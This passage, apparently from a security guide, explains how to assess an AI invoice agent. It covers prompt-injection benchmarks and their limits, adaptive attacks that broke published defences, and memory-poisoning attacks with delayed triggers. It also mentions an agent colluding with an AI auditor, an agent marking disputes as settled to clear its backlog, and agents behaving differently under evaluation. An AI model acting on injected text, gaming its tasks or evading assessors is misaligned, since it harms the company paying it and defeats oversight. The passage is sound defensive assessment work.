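| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's output and any changes to the simulated accounts and files. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might take over the judge too. The code checks the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that a single run can meet both, so an agent that pays the right bill and also leaks a file may count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

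*SecOPD* also gives the case counts for version 1.2.1, in which office work makes up 59 per cent of the cases, up from 38 per cent. Overall scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. An agent that failed 10 per cent of the banking cases and none of the others would have an overall attack success rate of 1.5 per cent, so the invoice company should ask for the banking result separately.

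### Where current models stand

In 2024, the best models completed less than 66 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time. Current models do much better, and some developers have moved to harder tests. One is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced a test on which Claude models had scored close to the maximum.

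On this benchmark, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on the first try and 2.0 per cent within 15 tries. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the same benchmark.

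Results also depend on how the hostile text reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat but a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The second rate matters more to the invoice company because its attackers use e-mail.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, isolated the effect of an attack's entry point by putting the same hostile text in either a tool's result or its description. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time through results and 74.6 per cent through descriptions. The pattern was reversed for GPT-4.1, with 54.9 per cent through results and 6.8 per cent through descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of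 models, the two models' ranking changed with the entry point, so a buyer who tested only one could easily pick the wrong model.

For most of the models, testing only tool results understated the risk only slightly. The median understatement was 1.4 percentage points, and two models accounted for most of the 9.1-point average. But the company can't know in advance whether its own model is one of the exceptions. Some defences also worked less well outside tool results. Repeating the user's request to the model, for example, helped against hostile tool results but left much more risk from tool descriptions. The company should therefore send its test attacks through every entry point on its map that an outsider can write to.

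### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to defend against over time, because developers can train models and tune filters on it while real attackers look for new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defence.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models of the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and British government testers then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces,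 which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a company's system.

The method is still sound, although that model is long obsolete. The invoice company could give its developers two-thirds of its hostile test e-mails and keep the rest for the assessor. If the agent resists the first group much better than the second, the developers have probably tuned it to the examples they were given.

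The problem affects defences as well as models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Adaptive tests take a lot of computation because each attempt may require a complete run of the agent. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, used a standard attack on all of AgentDojo's tasks but adaptive attacks on only 80 pairs of tasks and goals, none of them from banking. An assessor who reads that a defence survived adaptive attacks should check which cases the researchers used.

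### A competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

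Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors. The correlation between capability and safety was weak and could have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends comparing models on security before adopting one.

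The 0.5 per cent rate includes every failed experiment by every participant, but a real attacker would keep whatever worked. At least one participant broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. They call the competition's rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Those are real advantages, but a patient attacker who had tested an e-mail beforehand could still do far better than the average participant.

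Attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weaker ones too. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from one weak model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Opus 4.5. Public attack collections are therefore a poor test of a strong hosted model. The researchers understandably published only 95 attacks, none of which had transferred to any closed model. A company that tested its hosted agent with those 95 might get a perfect score but learn almost nothing about how the agent handles stronger attacks. The researchers offer tests on the full collection by request.

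### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the invoice company sends its agent 300 hostile e-mails and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. By this method, zero successes in Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios are compatible with a rate of up to 2.3 per cent, if each scenario counts as one independent attempt.

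If the company receives 60 hostile invoices a year and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45 per cent

This is an upper limit based on the test, not a forecast, and the true rate may be much lower. The company would need about 3,500 attempts without a success to bring the limit below 5 per cent.

The test attempts themselves may not be independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 e-mails sent ten times each, the company may learn little more than it would from 30 attempts, and 30 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10 per cent. An assessor should therefore count distinct attacks rather than total attempts.

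The assumption that attempts are independent can fail in real attacks too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. In some cases the attack evidently failed however often it was repeated. CAISI found something similar when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, whereas at least one of 25 independent tries at 57 per cent would almost certainly have succeeded.

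For the company, 60 copies of one e-mail could therefore all fail or nearly all succeed. At an average success rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year whether or not the attempts are linked, but linked attempts could cause several losses in the same week. Real attackers also learn from failures, so their later e-mails may work better than their first.

The statistics also depend on the test resembling normal use. For alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

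### Testing the code separately from the model

The company can test its €5,000 payment limit with a few well-chosen requests instead of 3,500 e-mails. Because the limit is ordinary code, a tester can bypass the model and send requests straight to the payment tool, as if an attacker had already taken control of the agent. The tester can try exactly €5,000, one cent more, a negative amount, another currency, and an account that differs from the approved one by a single digit.

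These tests are easy enough to repeat after every code change. They can also catch faults that the e-mail tests miss. If the model refuses all 300 hostile e-mails, no bad request reaches the payment tool, so the tool's check could be broken without anyone noticing. The e-mail tests are still necessary for actions that code can't easily judge, such as an outgoing message that reveals a contract price in words.

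### What tests seldom cover

Most injection tests finish within one session, and MPBench's memory tests only partly fill the gap this leaves. The competition limited the agent to one turn and gave the attacker one place to write. Such a test would miss an e-mail that plants a false account number in the agent's memory and causes harm two weeks later.

Combinations of components also get little attention. Zheng and colleagues include attacks in which the attacker plants a trigger in memory and a later user request sets it off. The invoice company could try a harmless version by putting a false delivery rule in an e-mail, letting the agent summarise the session, and then sending an ordinary invoice in a new session. The mail reader, the summary and the memory might each pass when tested separately, even if the attack succeeds when they work together.

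The user tasks in these tests can also be too simple. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises benchmarks in which the agent can usually choose its actions from the user's request alone. Such benchmarks favour defences that fix the plan early. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the request leaves open. Only 18 requests specify everything, 30 leave out some of the values the agent needs, and 12 leave open which actions to take, as an instruction to "settle the disputed invoices" would.

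*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* also criticizes most benchmarks for recording only whether an attack succeeded, often by checking for an exact result. Such a benchmark would count an agent as safe if it started to leak a price list but got the address wrong. The company should therefore also record how far each attack got.

### The IETF draft benchmark

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that covers more of the system, with 55 metrics in four dimensions. The China Mobile team submitted it in July as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

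| Dimension | Metrics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | 10 | Does the model remember a safety rule in the middle of a very long text? |
| Interaction security | 14 | Does a tool act on another tool's falsified output? |
| Operational security | 9 | After an emergency shutdown, is any process still running? |
| Basic security | 22 | Does an instruction planted in one session take effect in the next? |

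Each metric is the share of test cases that the agent passes, and a case counts as a failure if the agent doesn't respond in time. Weighted averages combine the metrics into a score for each dimension, and then combine those scores into a total out of 100. Agents that score 80 or more are low-risk, those from 60 to below 80 are medium-risk, and the rest are high-risk.

The wide coverage is useful, but the total score can hide a serious weakness. If all weights are equal, an agent that failed every memory-poisoning case and passed everything else would score 98.9. Han and colleagues require a low-risk agent to have no medium-risk or high-risk defects, but their criteria don't include a way to grade defects. An agent with a score of 98.9 and one high-risk defect fits none of the three levels. The draft also sets no minimum number of cases, so an agent could get a perfect result from five attempts.

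The draft is a first version, meant to inform and not to become a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The IETF allows people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. The invoice company can use the 55 metrics as a checklist, but a supplier that advertises compliance with them is not complying with an IETF standard.

### Drills for the operator

Some controls work only if people know how to use them. The draft includes tests of shutdown, revoked authorisations, damaged memory and log records, which the company can turn into drills. The drills should be unannounced and occasionally take place when the agent's main developer is on holiday.

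For the first drill, the company revokes the agent's mail credential while a test program sends a request with it every ten seconds. The drill measures the time from the decision to revoke to the last request that succeeds. Suppose this takes 14 minutes because staff had trouble finding the right settings page and the old token then took a while to expire. If the payment credential behaves the same way and the agent can make one payment of up to €5,000 a minute, the delay could cost €70,000, unless a daily limit stops the payments sooner. The drill should also include scheduled jobs and helper agents, which may have their own credentials.

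In a memory drill, the company plants a harmless false note, such as a made-up delivery day for the packaging supplier, and the agent works with it for three days in the test copy. Then someone who doesn't know which note is false gets a complaint about a wrong delivery day. That person has to find the note, remove everything derived from it and restore the rest. Afterwards, the company asks the agent about the delivery day and counts the genuine notes that were lost. In a separate test from the draft, someone edits the stored memory file directly and restarts the agent, which should raise an alarm and refuse to load the file. With a hosted memory service, only the vendor may be able to run that test.

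To practise tracing, an assessor picks one payment and one outgoing e-mail from the previous month and gives the staff an hour to explain each from the logs. They should be able to name the message that started the task, the memory entries and documents the model read, the model version, every tool call and the person who approved the result. Under the draft, logs should contain session and user identifiers with timestamps in milliseconds, and operators should keep them for at least six months. If the staff have to ask the agent why it made the payment, they fail the drill, because its answer would be newly written text and not a record.

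### When to test again

A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces, so the company should repeat its attack tests before it accepts a new version. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and it notes comparable regressions in the documentation for GPT-5.5.

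| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Attacks through every entry point, false alarms and task completion |
| New or updated tool, or a changed tool description | Attacks through that tool and in combination with the others |
| Change to the harness, memory service or standing instructions | Tests across sessions, and direct tests of the code checks |
| New staff in accounts or IT | The three drills |
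| An incident or near miss | The same attack, with several variations |
| No known change | A small fixed set every week and the full tests every quarter |

Han and colleagues recommend monthly or quarterly checks for low-risk agents. The company runs the weekly set because a provider may change a hosted model without the company noticing. Fixed attacks overstate safety, but they are useful for detecting such changes. If the agent refused the instructions in the same 20 e-mails every week and then follows two of them, something has changed. The company should hold the agent's payments for approval until it finds the cause.

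## Judging the whole stack in a worked assessment

Tests show how each control behaves, but someone still has to decide what the invoice agent may do. The company needs outside criteria for that decision, and government bodies have published several sets since January 2026.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The most detailed is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with five cybersecurity agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

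The main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. If the packaging supplier can send its invoices as structured data, for example, ordinary code can compare them with the contract, and no model has to read the supplier's e-mail.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

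| Risk | The agencies' scenario | A similar fault in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's access to approve payments | A bought-in currency converter can influence the payment form |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on an outdated approval | The payment tool uses last month's copy of the supplier list |
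| Behaviour | An update agent deletes firewall logs because a user outside the privileged IT group asked it to | The agent marks disputes as settled to clear its backlog |
| Structural | Agents keep handing each other unclear subtasks, accept invented results and pick a malicious tool | A warehouse search fails, so the agent takes the quantity from the supplier's e-mail |
| Accountability | Several agents share a task such as approving payments, and scattered logs hide which of them made a mistake | The memory vendor and the harness number their sessions differently |

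In the procurement scenario, the attacker's payments appear in the logs under the agent's own trusted identity. The records look legitimate, which delays detection.

Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts more than 100 recommendations across design, development, deployment and operation. Several are specific enough for an assessor to test:

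- Designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent never does.
- The system checks authorisation at every request.
- Each agent has its own identity, and the system refuses any agent missing from a trusted register.
- The agent cannot write to the logs, and a person reviews any request to delete them.
- In uncertain cases, the agent stops and refers the matter to a person.
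- The operator extends the agent's autonomy in stages and reduces it after failures.

An appendix lists prerequisites for using agents at all, including credentials that expire when the job is done and a tested plan for incidents. Another is that owners use only components they fully understand. Nobody can meet that literally with a hosted model, but the company can understand what the model's requests can reach, which is probably the most an assessor can ask.

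The guidance has no pass mark and doesn't define "low-risk". On a strict reading, the invoice agent fails because it handles contract prices and bank details. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also tell operators to require approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work, and recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that classification, comparing an invoice with the warehouse count is low-risk, but paying it is not. Judging each action separately is more workable for an ordinary company, though a defence contractor should probably take the strict reading.

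### Which documents are binding

The Five Eyes guidance is not legally binding, although Mayer Brown expects it may influence regulators and industry standards. A large customer could make it binding on the invoice company by writing it into a contract.

NIST, the American standards institute, is developing "control overlays" for agents. An overlay is a selection of security controls from NIST's general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system, and NIST doesn't require organisations to use them. The invoice agent would fall under the single-agent overlay, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes as covering systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. However, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The only outline posted there concerns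 predictive AI. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's term for all AI, so the name doesn't limit the project to very advanced systems.) A supplier that advertised compliance with NIST's agent overlay at that point had no published overlay to comply with.

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices the same month in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents but may also apply to those that deploy them. The definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A payment that an attacker directed through a hostile e-mail would fall outside it, so the invoice company's own incident plan has to be broader.

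Singapore's framework is also voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's January announcement, describes it as guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* first recommends assessing and bounding the risks before deployment. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, and that the framework applies equally to agents they build and those they buy.

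China's Implementation Opinions, the guidelines that three government bodies issued in May, have more official weight but are not legislation. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises their three tiers of decisions: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies in those sectors once issued. The three tiers are the most useful part for an assessor because they apply to individual decisions rather than whole agents. Changing a supplier's bank details could belong to the first tier, releasing a payment to the second and filing an invoice to the third.

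The EU's AI Act is binding, but it probably doesn't class paying invoices as high-risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* that an amendment has postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses until December 2027. The company is therefore largely free to choose its criteria. Ordinary law still applies, and if the agent pays €4,180 to a thief, the company will usually still owe the supplier that amount.

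### The invoice agent against the Five Eyes criteria

Suppose the company's internal auditor assesses the agent in November, using the component map and testing both the live settings and the test copy. The auditor takes the criteria from the Five Eyes guidance because they are the most specific. All the findings in this example are invented.

The problem with the payment tool began in June, when a large supplier changed banks and the tool kept rejecting its invoices. A developer switched the tool's checks from "reject" to "warn" and forgot to switch them back. The same setting controls the €5,000 limit, so the live tool now accepts payments of any amount to any account and only shows the clerk a warning.

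| Component | Criterion | Evidence seen | Gap | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests based on realistic threats | 300 different hostile e-mails, all unsuccessful | The test can't rule out a 1 per cent success rate | Some hostile text may work | Run, with limits in code |
| Planner | Explicit control flow | Rewording an e-mail never changed the tool calls for routine invoices | The loop for disputed invoices can send e-mail | Hostile text could trigger a message | Run, but remove the mail sender from that loop |
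| Reflection | Saved versions and rollback | Developers restored last month's agent in 20 minutes | The agent can change its saved procedures alone | One bad lesson affects every supplier | A developer approves each change |
| Memory | Components the owner understands | The vendor's written statement that deletion is permanent | No evidence about backup copies | A false account number may return | Keep accounts, prices and contacts out of memory |
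| Contract store | Critical facts checked against several sources | A sample of 40 contracts | Three were suppliers' unsigned drafts | The agent may accept an inflated price | Index only signed contracts |
| Payment tool | Least privilege | Requests sent directly to the live tool | It accepts any account and any sum | Only the clerk stands in the way of a false payment | No access until the tool rejects both |
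| Mail sender | Approval where errors are costly | 50 e-mails asking for another supplier's price; one draft reply contained it | Nothing checks what goes to whom | The company can't undo a leak | A clerk approves every e-mail |
| Sandbox | Isolation | Every forbidden read, write and connection failed on the live system | None found | Scripts can't reach other data | Run |
| Approval | Effective human control | Five false payments in a test queue; the clerk released three | The screen doesn't show where the account number came from | The company pays a thief | Replace the screen |
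| Logs | No write access for the agent | Staff traced a payment in 40 minutes | Administrators can alter old entries | The company can't prove what happened | Run, and send signed copies to an outside party |

### Why the sandbox can't make up for the payment tool

The sandbox has the best result in the table, but it does nothing to protect payments made through the payment tool. A false account number never enters the sandbox on its way from the mailbox to the bank. If the controls on that route fail independently, the chance that a false payment gets through is

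*m* × *t* × *c*

where *m* is the chance that the model uses the false number, *t* the chance that the tool accepts it and *c* the chance that the clerk releases the payment. An ordinary-looking invoice with a thief's account number contains no instruction to resist, so *m* is close to 1. In "warn" mode, *t* is also 1. The clerk released three of the five test payments, which is a small sample but suggests a *c* of about 0.6. The result is 0.6. Switching the tool back to "reject" brings *t*, and therefore the result, to zero for any account missing from the supplier list. A better sandbox changes none of the three numbers.

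An average score would hide the payment tool's failure. Suppose the other nine components had each scored 90 out of 100 and the payment tool had scored 0. The average would be 81, above the 80 points that the IETF draft benchmark requires for its low-risk level. Perfecting the sandbox would raise the average to 82, but the payment tool could still send any sum to any account.

Using the lowest score instead would reveal the weakness in the payment tool, but it can be too harsh. An agent whose model followed every injected instruction would score 0 even if code checks blocked every harmful action. Controls on the same route can stop what the others miss, but an attacker can choose the route with the weakest controls. The auditor should therefore judge the controls on each route together, then judge the agent by its weakest route. At the invoice company, the weakest route is the one to the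 bank, and the next weakest runs from the contract store to outgoing mail.

### The verdict

The agent may continue to read invoices, search signed contracts, query warehouse records, run scripts in the sandbox and propose payments in a report to the clerk. Staff can correct mistakes in these steps before any money moves.

Outgoing e-mails need a clerk's approval, and changes to saved procedures need a developer's. Changes to suppliers' bank details stay with people entirely.

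The agent loses access to the payment form until the company has made three changes. The live tool must reject unlisted accounts and sums above €5,000, the tool must enforce a daily limit, and the approval screen must show the source of the account number. The auditor then repeats the direct requests and the false payments. In the meantime the clerk enters the payments, which takes about 33 hours a month at one minute each. This gives the company a strong incentive to finish quickly, and correcting the setting takes only minutes.

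The agent has handled about 10,000 invoices since June without a known loss, and the finance director might raise this as an objection. The record doesn't show how many thieves submitted false invoices. If none did, it isn't evidence of how the tool would handle one.

Once the changes pass, the agent should get its access back in stages, perhaps starting with 200 invoices a month from long-standing suppliers. The clerk releases every payment at first.

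### If the company ran the memory service itself

If the company moved only the memory service onto its own servers, it could inspect the database and backups after deleting a note, edit a stored file to see whether the agent raises an alarm, and keep its notes on prices away from the vendor. The auditor would no longer depend on a written statement. If those tests passed, the agent could again save notes about suppliers' contacts, subject to a clerk's approval.

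The company would also have to handle the updates, backups and monitoring that the vendor had provided. One administrator might be able to change both a note and the log entry that recorded it, which was harder when the vendor held the notes. The auditor would have to test all of this before the new service handled live invoices.

The decision on payments would stay the same. A hostile e-mail can plant a false note in a database on any server, and the live tool would still accept the account number. The migration might take months and would improve one row of the table, whereas restoring the payment setting would close the most dangerous route in an afternoon. A company that judged its agent mainly by how much of it ran in-house could easily make the mistake of migrating first.

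### Who should assess, and with what evidence

The internal auditor found the changed setting by sending requests to the live tool, which an outsider with less access might not have managed. But the auditor may report to the same director who wants the agent to keep paying. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence is a matter of degree and grade it in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the assessor | What the assessor's tools share with the agent | What tampering the evidence would reveal |
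|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | None, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | A separate firm that the operator pays | At most a cloud service | Later changes by the operator or provider, thanks to signatures and an outside witness |
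| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the assessor, who has enforceable access | No AI components; the assessor may use fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Fabrication by the provider, because protected hardware certifies which code made the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An assessor who runs the agent's own model on the agent's own reports gets 0, even if a regulator appointed them.

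Shared tools matter because similar models tend to miss the same things. Suppose the agent and an AI assessor each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 10 per cent, both miss 1 per cent when the correlation *ρ* is 0. When *ρ* is 1, both miss 10 per cent and the assessor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families that together were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, so both would miss roughly 5 per cent. The Five Eyes guidance recommends having agents check each other's outputs but doesn't ask for different models, so a company could follow it and gain very little.

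A person who repeats a check by hand uses none of the agent's AI components, and neither does a script that compares an account number with the supplier list. But if the script got its data through the agent's connector, it would be exposed to that connector's errors.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that matches orders, invoices and deliveries. They consider four kinds of fault: an injected note that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. In one arrangement, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this team would find 5.9 per cent of the missed faults of the first two kinds and none of the other two. They calculate that an outside firm with a different model, fixed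 matching rules and certified records would find at least 77.3 per cent of the missed faults of every kind.

These percentages come from assumed inputs, not from audits. The 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions, and a more cautious assumption lowers the 77.3% to 45.8%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so we can learn little from it about a capable internal team. The zeros are more convincing, because if an operator can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, no assessor can find the change by reading that log.

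In the same calculation, an internal team with different tools and certified records reveals at least 51.6 per cent of each kind of fault, compared with 8.9 per cent for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. The exact gap depends on the assumptions, but the invoice company can reasonably improve its evidence and tools before it pays for an outside firm.

Averages are misleading here too. In 92 per cent of all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated the protection that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated. The lowest grade overstated it in 27 per cent.

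The invoice company's auditor gets a 1 for control and a 3 for the fixed checks on the payment tool. The logs, which administrators can alter, get a 1. The memory vendor's statement would presumably get a 0. Relying on it would reduce the whole assessment to 0, because the evidence grade is that of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. Keeping account details out of memory avoids this, since payments no longer depend on whether the vendor deletes notes.

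That leaves an overall grade of 1, which meets Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for low-risk systems. For high-risk systems, they suggest a 2 in every respect. This assessment is therefore good enough for an agent that reads and compares. Before the company lets the agent pay anyone without a clerk, an outside firm should repeat the tests using signed logs. A named person with the authority to withhold approval, not an AI system, should sign the result.

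### How a careful assessment can still mislead

A supplier's statement is the weakest kind of evidence, but even an authentic record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 public web addresses whose operator excluded 82 because a size limit may have cut the readings short. A signature on a truncated reading would still have been valid, even though the reading covered only part of the page. If the memory vendor's export stops after 1,000 notes, the auditor may search it for a false account number, find nothing and draw the wrong conclusion. The auditor should ask whether the export finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

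The agent in the test copy may also differ from the live one. At the invoice company, the test copy still had its payment checks set to "reject", so it would have passed every test. A matching version number doesn't prove that the two are the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safeguards that silently loaded only some of its rules under its usual name and version. The auditor should therefore record the settings and rules that the live system has loaded. Some test invoices should also look routine, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

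An assessment can become outdated after sign-off because the agent keeps changing. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment. The invoice company's verdict should list the exact versions and settings it covers: the model, harness, tool descriptions, standing instructions, credentials and payment checks. A small program that the agent cannot access can compare that list with the live system every night. If the payment checks differ, the program suspends the agent's access to the payment form until someone has repeated the tests. The nightly comparison would have caught the June change within a day.

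The program can't detect when a provider changes a hosted model without changing its name, so the company still needs its weekly attack tests. The verdict should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months away. Otherwise, the finance director could still cite it after the company has replaced half the components it describes.
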